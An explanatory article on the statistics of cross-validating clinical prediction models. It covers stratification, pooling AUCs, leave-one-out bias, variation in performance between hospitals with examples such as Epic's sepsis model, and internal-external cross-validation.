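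Grouped splitting also doesn't stop a model from learning to recognise people. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, M. A. Little describes how complex models can learn a link between identity and diagnosis from many records of few people. Testing on new people keeps this link from raising the score, but the final model may still rely on it and perform worse than it could.

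Refitting every step does not prevent leakage if the analyst has already used the full dataset to design the model. Rosenblatt and colleagues give the example of a researcher who compares patients with healthy people, notices which brain networks differ, and then builds a model from those networks. The choice of networks already depends on the test patients' outcomes, even if the code refits everything correctly in each fold.

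Pretrained models are the hardest to check for leakage, because refitting would mean repeating the original training without the test patients, which few clinical teams would have the resources to do. A team that doesn't know what data the model was trained on can test it on records written after the training data's cutoff date.

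## How does stratification change the spread?

Stratification can lower the spread even when there is no data leakage. The invented study used stratified folds, so each fold had exactly 12 patients with the outcome. In random folds this number would vary, which would considerably increase the spread of some scores.

### Folds without events

Stratification mainly solves a practical problem with rare outcomes. Suppose 20 of 200 patients had the outcome, and an analyst divides all 200 at random into ten folds of 20. A fold has two patients with the outcome on average, but it may have none. For a particular fold, the probability of this is:

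(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (161/181) = 0.109

The probability that at least one of the ten folds has no patients with the outcome is about 74%. Such a fold has no AUC because it has no pairs of patients with and without the outcome to compare. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, warn that some software then fails, while other software skips the fold or silently substitutes a zero. If the other nine folds each had an AUC of 0.82, one zero would lower the mean to 0.74 and produce a standard deviation of 0.26 across the folds.

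Stratification gives every fold two patients with the outcome, so the AUC can always be calculated, but it is still very noisy. For a fold with 2 patients who had the outcome and 18 who did not, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives an expected spread of 0.19 at an AUC of 0.82.

### How much of the spread does stratification remove?

The developers of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, added stratification to deal with such folds, which the *StratifiedKFold* documentation calls an engineering problem rather than a statistical one. The user guide also warns that stratification "can artificially shrink the spread" across folds because it hides some of the variation that comes from having few patients.

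How much stratification shrinks the spread depends on the score. The AUC does not depend directly on the share of patients who have the outcome, although it is noisier when a fold has fewer such patients. In the invented study, using random folds instead would raise the expected spread of the AUC only from 0.078 to about 0.080, so stratification cannot explain the reported spread of 0.02.

Precision, the share of flagged patients who really have the outcome, is much more sensitive. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 75% in every fold, and random folds of 60 contain 8, 12, 12, 12 and 16 patients with the outcome:

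| Patients with and without the outcome | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 52 | 6 | 13 | 31.6% |
| 12 and 48 | 9 | 12 | 42.9% |
| 16 and 44 | 12 | 11 | 52.2% |

Precision has a spread of 7.3 percentage points across the five folds, although the model performs equally well on both kinds of patient in each fold. With stratified folds, precision would be 42.9% in every fold and the spread would be zero.

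In practice, chance also affects which patients the model classifies correctly. Allowing for this, the expected spread of the precision is about 11 points with random folds and 7 with stratified ones. Dividing by √5 gives error bars of 4.8 and 3.3 points. If someone tested the same model on 300 new patients, the true standard error would be about 4.8 points, because the new sample might contain 50 or 70 patients with the outcome instead of 60. The stratified folds all have the same outcome rate, so their spread leaves this uncertainty out. The 3.3-point error bar would be right only if the researchers had deliberately recruited 60 patients with the outcome and 240 without.

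Stratification can still make the score itself more precise. Forman and Scholz note that it reduces variation in experimental results, which makes it easier to identify the best of several methods.

A constructed example by Baygin and colleagues could make the benefit of stratification look larger than it is. In their dataset of 120 cases, 20 of them positive, accuracy over 20 repetitions had a standard deviation of 5.3 points with random test groups and 1.2 points with stratified five-fold cross-validation. Most of this difference probably arises because each random test group had only 18 cases, while each cross-validated score used all 120.

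### What stratifying by outcome leaves to chance

Even when stratification puts twelve patients with the outcome in each fold, those patients may differ greatly between folds. One fold could contain most of the severe cases, or most of the patients from one hospital. If 10 of the 300 patients have a rare form of the disease, there is an almost 50% chance that at least one of the five folds contains none of them.

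In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, J. M. Gorriz simulated datasets with such hidden subgroups. Each of two diagnoses had a common subgroup that made up 60% of its cases and one or more rarer subgroups. Stratifying the five folds balanced the diagnoses but not the subgroups. With 50 cases in total and one rarer subgroup per diagnosis, a fold contains about two cases from each rarer subgroup on average, and sometimes none.

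Gorriz compared two ways of setting an upper limit on a classifier's error. One added a safety margin to the cross-validated error, and the other added one to the training error of a classifier fitted to all the cases. With 50 cases, the simplest version gave limits of 0.395 from the cross-validated error and 0.381 from the training error. With 5,000 cases, both were 0.239. Gorriz attributes the small-sample difference partly to folds that under-represent the rarer subgroups, which makes the fitted models less alike.

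That explanation is plausible, but this comparison does not separate it from other causes. The formula for the simplest limit adds a margin of about 0.173 at this sample size. Subtracting that margin leaves a cross-validated error of 0.222 and a training error of 0.208. The true error was about 0.23, so the cross-validated error was closer. Training error is usually too low, and each cross-validated model learned from only 40 cases. These two effects could produce the same gap even if every fold had the right mix of subgroups.

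An analyst can stratify by more than the outcome, but the categories soon contain too few patients. In the invented study, stratifying by outcome, sex and the three hospitals would divide the 60 patients with the outcome into six categories of about ten, or two per fold. The extra stratification would also make the folds more alike, which could reduce the spread further without any change to the model.

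Another option is to group similar cases with a clustering algorithm and use the clusters to form the folds. *Comparing Cluster-Based Cross-Validation Strategies for Machine Learning Model Evaluation* (Spezia, 2025) tested several versions of this on 20 datasets. Combining clusters with stratification gave the lowest bias and variance when the outcomes were balanced. When they were imbalanced, as in most clinical studies, ordinary stratification consistently did better.

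### Keeping patients together

Grouped splitting keeps all of a patient's records in one fold, so it can be impossible to give every fold the same outcome rate. Suppose a dataset has 60 scans that show the disease, and 30 of them come from one patient. Five balanced folds would need 12 of these scans each, but the fold containing that patient would have at least 30.

Baygin and colleagues advise keeping each patient's scans in the same fold, even if the folds become unbalanced. They also point out that the number of patients with the outcome limits the number of folds, however many scans there are. If the 60 scans came from only four patients, at least one of five folds would contain no diseased scans.

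scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* offers a compromise. It never splits a patient's records, and it balances the outcomes as well as it can within that limit:

1. The algorithm sorts the patients by how unevenly their records are divided between the outcomes. A patient with many scans that all show the disease comes early, because such patients are the hardest to place.
2. It takes one patient at a time and puts all their records into the fold where they leave the outcomes most evenly distributed.
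3. It continues until every patient has a fold, without going back to change earlier choices.

The algorithm never revisits a choice, so it can miss a perfectly balanced division. The scikit-learn user guide notes that a new random seed changes the order only among patients with equally uneven records. If patients have very different numbers of scans, repeating the procedure may produce similar folds each time. The results would then seem less dependent on the split than they are.

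### Averaging or pooling the AUC

An analyst can get one AUC from five folds by calculating an AUC in each fold and averaging them, as in the invented study, or by pooling all 300 predictions and calculating a single AUC. The two results can differ because the pooled AUC compares predictions from different models.

For example, two folds might each contain one patient with the outcome and one without. In the first fold, the model gives the patient with the outcome a risk of 60% and the other patient 40%. In the second, a different model gives the patient with the outcome 30% and the other patient 10%. Both models rank their patients perfectly, so the average AUC is 1. In the pooled data, the patient with the outcome at 30% ranks below the patient without it at 40%. There are four ways to pair a patient who has the outcome with one who doesn't, and one of those pairs is in the wrong order,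 so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

Forman and Scholz found a gap of this kind in a real text-classification task with 38 positive cases and four stratified folds. The AUCs were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, averaging 92%, but the pooled AUC was only 80%. The scores in two of the folds were on clearly different scales from the rest. Forman and Scholz recommend averaging, and the scikit-learn guide warns against using pooled predictions to measure performance. Baygin and colleagues generally prefer a pooled curve because it is more transparent.

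Averaging the AUC across folds seems better than pooling the predictions, because a hospital will use one model and so will never rank patients using risks from different models. The pooled AUC is still a useful check. If it is much lower than the average, retraining shifts the predicted risks, which the spread of the AUC across folds cannot show.

The average also has a weakness, because the folds leave out most of the possible comparisons. The invented study has 60 × 240 = 14,400 pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, but the five folds compare only 5 × 576 = 2,880 of them. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* shows that this adds noise, which grows with the number of folds. Leave-pair-out cross-validation removes this noise by training a model without one pair, comparing the two patients' predicted risks, and repeating this for every pair, which would require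 training 14,400 models here.

Pooling works better for scores that combine precision and sensitivity, such as the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. In a task with 15 positive cases among 1,504, Forman and Scholz got an F1 score of 69% by averaging over four folds and 58% by adding up the correct and incorrect classifications from all folds before calculating the score. In their simulations, only pooling was almost unbiased. Averaging is biased because one missed case can lower a small fold's F1 score far more than one extra correct case can raise it.

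### Why leave-one-out can make a useless model look worse than chance

Pooling predictions across folds causes a more serious problem when the outcome rate in the training data changes from fold to fold. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that the problem is worst when each fold is a single patient. An AUC can't be calculated from one patient, so the analyst has to pool the predictions.

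In the invented study, when a patient with the outcome is left out, 59 of the 299 training patients have the outcome, or 19.7%. When a patient without it is left out, 60 of the 299 do, or 20.1%. Suppose a model predicts the outcome rate in its training data for everyone, without using the predictors. Every patient with the outcome then gets a prediction of 19.7%, and every patient without it gets 20.1%. All 14,400 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without are ranked in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0 when it should be 0.5.

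Real models show a weaker version of this effect, because their predictions also tend towards the average of the training data. Austin and colleagues tested several models on random data. Logistic regression had a mean AUC of 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour method each had 0.48. With a strong penalty, logistic regression had an AUC of 0. Leave-one-out can therefore lead an analyst to choose too weak a penalty, as happened when Austin and colleagues reanalysed a study of side effects from cancer immunotherapy.

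Stratification removes the bias only if it is exact. When Austin and colleagues left out five cases at a time, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.50 on random data with an outcome rate of 20%, because each group could contain exactly one case with the outcome. At a rate of 10%, some groups had one and others had none, and the average AUC was below 0.45. The invented study does not have this problem, because each of its five training sets has 240 patients, 48 of them with the outcome.

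Austin and colleagues propose a correction for leave-one-out. Each time the analyst leaves out a patient, they also remove one random training patient with the opposite outcome, which keeps the outcome rate in the training set constant. On 49 public datasets, each reduced to 50 cases, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four reanalyses of published clinical data, the gains were only 0.005 to 0.021.

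### When equal outcome rates mislead

Stratified folds all have the outcome rate of the development data, so they are a poor guide to scores such as precision if the rate will differ in real use. Baygin and colleagues give an example of a model with a sensitivity of 68%, a specificity of 96% and an AUC of 0.934. At the same threshold, its precision is 94.4% when half the patients have the disease and 47.2% when only 5% do. The model's precision would be near 94% in every stratified fold from the first group, and this small spread would not show that more than half of the alerts could be false in the second group.

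Random folds would not solve this problem. In the invented study, their outcome rates would mostly lie between about 10% and 30%, so they could not show what happens at 5%. It is better to calculate the precision directly for each outcome rate p that the model may meet:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If sensitivity and specificity are both 75%, precision is 43% at the invented study's outcome rate of 20% and 14% at a rate of 5%. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may not be true at another hospital.

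## How much does performance change in new populations?

A model's sensitivity, specificity, AUC and calibration often change at another hospital. Across several hundred heart disease models, a model's AUC varied between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.055, nearly three times the fold spread in the invented study. The fold spread includes none of this variation, so researchers have to measure it by external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from another place, period or study.

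### Why random folds miss differences between settings

A model's score on one group of patients has three parts:

score = average over all settings + effect of this setting + sampling error

The between-setting standard deviation, τ, describes how much the effect of the setting varies from one setting to another. In the invented study, all five folds come from one hospital and one period, so this effect is the same in every fold. Like any error the folds share, it changes their mean score but not their spread. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* likewise notes that hospital, time period and ethnicity are the same in the training and internal validation data.

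When an analyst pools patients from several hospitals and forms the folds at random, each fold has about the same mix of hospitals. A model that works well at one hospital and badly at another therefore gets similar scores in every fold, and the spread of those scores does not show the difference between hospitals.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that looked for hip fractures in X-rays from several sites. Its AUC was 0.78 on a random test group. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients on age, sex, pain and other characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched them on the scanner and on how urgently doctors had ordered the X-ray. The network had apparently relied on which patients went to which scanner, a pattern that a random split leaves intact.

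### What changes from one setting to another

Several kinds of difference can affect a model, and they do not all harm the same measure of performance:

| What differs | Usual effect on the AUC | Usual effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Range of patients | Falls if the patients are more alike | Little, if the model is correct |
| Outcome rate, for reasons the model leaves out | Often little | Predicted risks are too high or too low on average |
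| Measurements and definitions | May fall | Often worsens more than the AUC |
| Treatment | May fall if treatment prevents outcomes in high-risk patients | Predicted risks are too high for patients who get better treatment |
| Time | Often little | Tends to drift as the other factors change |

The AUC can change when patients have a different range of risks, even if every predicted risk is correct. Suppose that half of the patients at hospital A have a risk of 10% and the other half have a risk of 50%. A model that gives everyone the correct risk has an AUC of 0.74. At hospital B, the two halves have risks of 20% and 40%. The outcome rate is 30% at both hospitals and the predicted risks are still correct, but the AUC at hospital B is 0.62 because the patients' risks are closer together.

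A change in the outcome rate over time mainly harms calibration. One example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, the model predicted nearly three deaths for each one that occurred. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the worsening calibration.

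A model's measured performance also depends on how the outcome is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 patient visits. Its performance varied substantially between three common definitions of sepsis.

Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model can also perform worse where measurements are more careful than in its training data. If a team trains a model on hurried blood pressure readings, errors in the readings weaken their link with the outcome, so the model gives blood pressure too little weight for a hospital with precise readings. The predicted risks there would not be extreme enough.

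Successful use of a model can also make its predictions look wrong. If doctors treat patients with high predicted risks and prevent some of the outcomes, the model will seem to overestimate risk.

### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), compared cross-validation with tests in new populations, using five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia with 1,513 patients. Each trial compared a drug with a placebo and recorded symptoms on the same scale after four weeks, but the patients varied more. Two trials recruited adults with chronic illness, and the other three recruited adults in their first episode, older adults and teenagers.

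The team used 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict which patients would be in remission at four weeks. They fitted an elastic net, a regression that combines the LASSO and ridge penalties, and measured balanced accuracy, for which chance gives 0.50:

| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the training patients | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
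| Ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The results were similar with other definitions of improvement and with random forests. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may have differed too much between trials, or that the trials did not collect the most useful predictors. Results may also depend on details such as how a trial recruits patients. A model cannot learn the effect of such details from a single trial, because they are the same for every patient in it.

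The paper describes accuracy within the original trials as high, but only the scores on the training patients were high. Cross-validation had already lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.60, which is two thirds of the drop to the 0.54 found in other trials. Even the 0.60 may be slightly too high, because the team chose the best of 400 combinations of penalties using the same folds. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting training scores, but it is not an example of a high cross-validated score falling sharply in a new population. The models did only slightly better than chance in cross-validation, and they lost more than half of that advantage in other trials.

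Models of drug response in psychosis can perform similarly in a new population. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models trained on either 594 people with established schizophrenia or 323 people in their first episode, then tested on the other group. For remission at three months, balanced accuracy was 62.4% to 69% in the original groups and 63.5% to 65.7% in the other groups.

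### How much does the AUC vary between settings?

*Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) estimated τ from 1,603 published external validations of 469 cardiovascular disease models. Half of the models had only one validation, which is not enough to estimate τ for a single model, so the team estimated how τ is distributed across all of them. The fitted distribution has a mean of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.015, with τ between about 0.03 and 0.09 for 95% of models.

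The 2024 preprint of this study, *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, illustrates the problem using CRUSADE, a model that predicts major bleeding after some kinds of heart attack. Its first external validation gave an AUC of 0.82 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.87). After eight more validations, the pooled AUC was 0.69 (0.63 to 0.76), and the two intervals did not overlap. The 95% prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.89, which is very good.

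A prediction interval for a new setting has to include both the sampling error s in the existing estimate and the variation between settings:

95% prediction interval = AUC ± 1.96 × √(s² + τ²)

For the invented study, the patient counts give an approximate sampling error of 0.035. With τ = 0.055:

1. The sum of the squares is 0.035² + 0.055² = 0.00425.
2. The square root is 0.065.
3. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.13.

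The AUC at a new hospital could therefore be from about 0.69 to 0.95. The usual t-interval from the five fold scores would be only ±0.025, about a fifth as wide.

In this example, variation between settings accounts for about 70% of the variance, so a larger development study would help only a little. Using 3,000 patients instead of 300 would narrow the interval from ±0.13 to ±0.11, and more patients from the same hospital could hardly narrow it further. Adding external validations has a similar limit. EuroSCORE has 83, which make its average AUC very precise but do not remove the uncertainty about its AUC at a new hospital.

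The value of 0.055 may not suit every model. It comes from cardiovascular models published before April 2015, and settings in the literature may differ more from each other than two hospitals in the same city. The interval is also based on an average AUC of 0.82 elsewhere, which is optimistic because van Leeuwen and colleagues found that AUCs were systematically higher in development studies than in external validations.

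Calibration can vary even more than the AUC. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The 95% prediction interval for the AUC in a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see about a quarter as many deaths as the model predicted, or nearly twice as many.

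### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns staff about patients who may develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but independent evaluations found much lower performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients and found a pooled AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70).

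Nine of these sites were hospitals in a single network, and their AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The standard deviation between them was 0.07, larger than the average τ for the cardiovascular models. Sampling error explains almost none of this variation because every hospital had tens of thousands of patients. At the hospital with an AUC of 0.54, dividing the patients into five random folds would have given a spread of only about 0.004 by chance. That small spread would have given no sign that the same model had an AUC of 0.72 at another hospital in the network.

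The lower scores probably had other causes besides the change of hospital. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note that the original model used antibiotic orders as predictors, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. They also say that its developers had not defined sepsis by clinical criteria.

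Epic's second version, released in 2022, dealt with these problems and let each health system adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. The cut-off in the table is the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Cut-off (0 to 100) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
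| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

These AUCs are close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version did better than the original at every site. However, all four systems had adjusted the new version first, so the results do not show that one fixed model works everywhere. The cut-offs also differed greatly. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues think the model did better at Emory and MetroHealth partly because more of their sepsis cases began in the emergency department, where sepsis is easier to predict.

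Patel and colleagues found that Epic's model for predicting when a patient's condition will get worse had a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to the company's figure of 0.80. But the individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so the pooled figure did little to guarantee similar performance at any one hospital.

### How often does performance fall?

Imaging models usually do worse on external data, but the size of the fall varies widely. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms. Performance fell for 81% of them. It fell by at least 0.05 for 49% and by at least 0.10 for 24%. If the AUC in the invented study fell by 0.05 on average in new hospitals, the prediction interval would run from about 0.64 to 0.90.

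*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a smaller review of six studies published between 2022 and 2025, found milder changes. On external data, the AUC of a chest scan model fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and that of a prostate cancer system fell from 0.95 to 0.91. The AUC of a model that finds multiple sclerosis lesions fell from 0.95 to 0.93 when its training included artificial images, but its external AUC was only 0.84 when trained without them. Six studies are too few to show that imaging models now transfer better. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) found the opposite in its field, where internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUCs fell.

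The change in performance can differ widely even among models for one disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital, and a speech model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on other groups of speakers.

Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (2026), advise readers to treat scores without rigorous external validation as upper bounds. This is sensible, but external scores are sometimes higher. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, includes a model whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at another clinic, possibly because the patients there were different.

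Some models keep their AUC and their calibration. *Predicting the risk of emergency admission with machine learning* (2018) tested models on general practices in regions absent from the training data. The average AUC fell by less than 2% for each type of model, and the best model had an AUC of 0.826 and excellent calibration.

### What a fall in the AUC means

A model's AUC can fall when patients are more alike, even if the model is just as accurate for each kind of patient. Researchers tested 104 cardiovascular models on data from clinical trials, whose patients are often more alike than those in ordinary care. The median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the trials. After adjustment for the patients' characteristics, it was 0.68, so Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall to the narrower range of patients. Van Leeuwen and colleagues put the share at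 about half.

The hospital's next step depends on why the AUC fell. Refitting the model to local patients may help if the relationships between predictors and outcome have changed. If the patients are simply more alike, refitting will do little, and the hospital needs predictors that can separate them. In both cases, the hospital will get the lower AUC if it uses the model unchanged. A wider range of patients can also hide a loss of accuracy in the model's coefficients by keeping the AUC high.

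Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no model can be fully validated, because patients, measurements and treatment will always differ somewhere or change later. They reject calling a model valid once its external AUC passes 0.7 or 0.8. They also question journals that require an external validation in every development study, because a team might then report only the setting where its model did well. They would prefer fewer new models and more tests of promising ones, followed by a local check before use and monitoring afterwards.

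Good results from many varied settings are still much better evidence than one good result, and Van Calster and colleagues accept that such results are reassuring. A model's AUC in a new hospital is much easier to predict if validations show that its τ is near 0.03 than if τ is 0.09.

### Does a low fold spread predict a smaller fall?

None of the results above relate the fold spread to the later change in performance. The closest evidence is about the mean score. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) compared nine neural networks that detect heart murmurs in sound recordings. Their cross-validated AUCs were between about 0.82 and 0.90, but their performance on two external datasets was very different from these scores and differed between the two datasets.

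There is little reason to expect a strong link between the spread of cross-validation scores and how much performance changes in a new population. With small folds, the spread depends mostly on the number of test patients, which has no direct connection with how much hospitals differ. A comparison of published models might still find that those with low spreads lose less performance, because larger studies have both lower spreads and less overfitting. To test whether the spread itself predicts the loss, researchers would have to compare models with similar sample sizes, outcome rates and AUCs. Even then, models with similar scores could perform differently in a new population. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, found that nearly identical networks differed in performance on images from a new type of camera.

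## What is gained by using whole hospitals or periods as folds?

Cross-validation can measure differences between hospitals if each fold is a whole hospital instead of a random group of patients. Statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, recommend it for data from several hospitals, regions or studies. Chekroud and colleagues used it on five antipsychotic trials, leaving out each trial in turn.

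With five hospitals, it works like this:

1. The analyst puts hospital A aside and runs the whole training procedure on the patients of the other four.
2. The analyst tests the resulting model at hospital A and records its AUC and calibration, each with a standard error.
3. The analyst repeats these steps for hospitals B to E.
4. The analyst combines the five results in a random-effects meta-analysis, a method that allows the true performance to differ between hospitals. It estimates both the average performance and the between-setting standard deviation, τ.
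5. The analyst trains the final model on all five hospitals.

### Separating real differences from sampling error

Suppose each hospital has 300 patients, 60 of them with the outcome, and the five AUCs are 0.76, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.88. Each has a sampling error of about 0.035. The hospitals are the same size, so the calculation is simple:

1. The mean AUC is 0.82 and the variance of the five AUCs is 0.0020, which is a standard deviation of 0.045.
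2. Sampling error explains 0.035², or about 0.0012, of this variance. The remaining 0.0008 is the estimate of τ², so τ is about 0.028.
3. The standard error of the mean is √(0.0020 / 5), or 0.020.

The analyst can then calculate a prediction interval for a hospital that did not take part. With N hospitals, the formula in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* is:

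95% prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + standard error²)

Here t is the critical value from the t-distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom. For five hospitals it is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96, to allow for the uncertainty in τ. The interval is 0.82 ± 3.18 × √(0.0008 + 0.0004), or about 0.71 to 0.93. The ordinary 95% interval for the mean is 0.78 to 0.86, which is narrower because it is for average performance across hospitals, not performance at a new hospital.

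If the analyst had pooled the same 1,500 patients and divided them at random, the expected fold spread would have been about 0.035, however much the hospitals differed. The spread across whole hospitals contains information about transfer, but it also includes sampling error, which is greater at small hospitals. The raw spread therefore exaggerates the real differences, so the meta-analysis weights each hospital by 1 / (sampling error² + τ²). With τ = 0.028, a hospital with a sampling error of 0.01 gets about eight times the weight of one with a sampling error of 0.08. If τ were zero, it would get 64 times as much.

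Many papers report I² instead of τ. I² is the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not explain, which is 39% in this example. It does not show how much results differ between hospitals. If the hospitals were ten times as big and τ stayed the same, I² would rise to 86% only because sampling error would be smaller.

### How far single validations can disagree

In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) applied the method to subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. They refitted an existing model that predicts how well a patient will recover, using data from 11,931 patients in 14 trials and registries. After a bootstrap correction for optimism, the AUC was 0.77, with a narrow 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.79.

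Leaving out one study at a time gave AUCs from 0.52 to 0.84. A team with only one study for external validation would have found the model about as good as a coin toss if that study was the IMASH trial (0.52, interval 0.45 to 0.59), and excellent if it was Columbia University's registry (0.84, interval 0.82 to 0.86).

The 14 AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.079. Five random folds of the same patients should give a spread of only about 0.014. Some of the studies were tiny, the smallest with 60 patients, but sampling error explains only part of the variation. The published results imply a τ of about 0.07 and a prediction interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.89.

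De Winkel and colleagues also calculated the AUC expected in each study if the model's predicted risks were correct. In ISAT, a trial that had excluded 90% of the patients it screened, the expected AUC was 0.70 and the actual AUC was 0.68. The model did worse there mainly because the patients were so alike. In IMASH, the expected AUC was 0.78 and the actual AUC was 0.52. De Winkel and colleagues attribute this gap to the mix of patients too, but that seems wrong, because an unfavourable mix would have lowered the expected AUC as well. The calibration slope in IMASH was 0.10, so the predicted risks had almost no relation to the patients' outcomes. One possible reason is that IMASH had no data on aneurysm size or location, so the team had to impute both.

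Results can also be very consistent. Collins and colleagues describe a model of deterioration in COVID-19, developed from 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. When its developers left out each region in turn, the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77.

### Consistent ranking, inconsistent calibration

Van de Meent, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction*, used data on 1,453 pregnancies from six Dutch hospitals to predict death or serious complications in babies who had grown too slowly in the womb. Leaving out one hospital at a time gave a pooled AUC of 0.82 and a calibration slope of 0.95, and I² was 0% for both.

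The accuracy of the average predicted risk varied much more between hospitals. Calibration-in-the-large measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall, on the log-odds scale, where 0 is ideal. The pooled value was 0.04, but I² was 83%. Some hospitals had clearly more bad outcomes than the model predicted and others had clearly fewer, so the errors cancelled out in the average. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a predicted risk of 40% at a new hospital could mean an actual risk of anything from under 20% to about 70%.

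Most of this variation came from one hospital, Groningen, and van de Meent and colleagues suggest that its small sample of 147 may be the reason. That is a weak explanation, because I² already allows for the larger sampling error of a small hospital. They also report that the variation disappeared when they used only the three largest hospitals, but that analysis leaves out Groningen, where most of the variation arose. The I² of 0% for the AUC does not rule out variation between hospitals, because with only 60 to 416 patients per hospital, a τ of 0.03 could have gone undetected.

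Parsons, Blythe and colleagues (2024), in *An Electronic Medical Record–Based Prognostic Model for Inpatient Falls*, used far more data, covering 1,107,556 admissions and 6,004 falls at five Australian hospitals. Their model uses only routine records, such as age, type of ward and previous falls, and updates the risk every 12 hours. The average AUC was 0.899 a day after admission (95% interval 0.88 to 0.91) and 0.765 on the seventh day. Calibration was generally poor, with predicted risks too high at some hospitals and too low at others. They therefore suggest recalibrating the model at each hospital and using it to rank patients for fall prevention rather than applying a fixed risk threshold.

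The AUC also differed substantially between the five hospitals, especially later in the stay, when few patients were left. The hospitals ranged from 10,983 to 462,891 admissions, but the team gave them equal weight and did not estimate τ, so a reader cannot tell how much of the variation is real. A shortage of training data does not explain the differences, because the model tested on the largest hospital had the best results even though it had learned from the fewest falls.

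Adiprakoso, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2024) used five groups of cancer patients as folds in *Development of a prediction model for clinically-relevant fatigue*. They called performance consistent because the AUC was between 0.73 and 0.82. But calibration was poor, and none of the models they compared identified more than 37% of the patients who later had serious fatigue.

### Limits of the method

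A few hospitals give a very poor estimate of τ. In the example with five hospitals, chance alone would produce at least as much variation about 16% of the time, so τ could be zero, but it could also be as high as 0.12. With 20 hospitals, the 95% interval around the observed standard deviation would run from 0.76 to 1.46 times its value, compared with 0.60 to 2.87 times for five.

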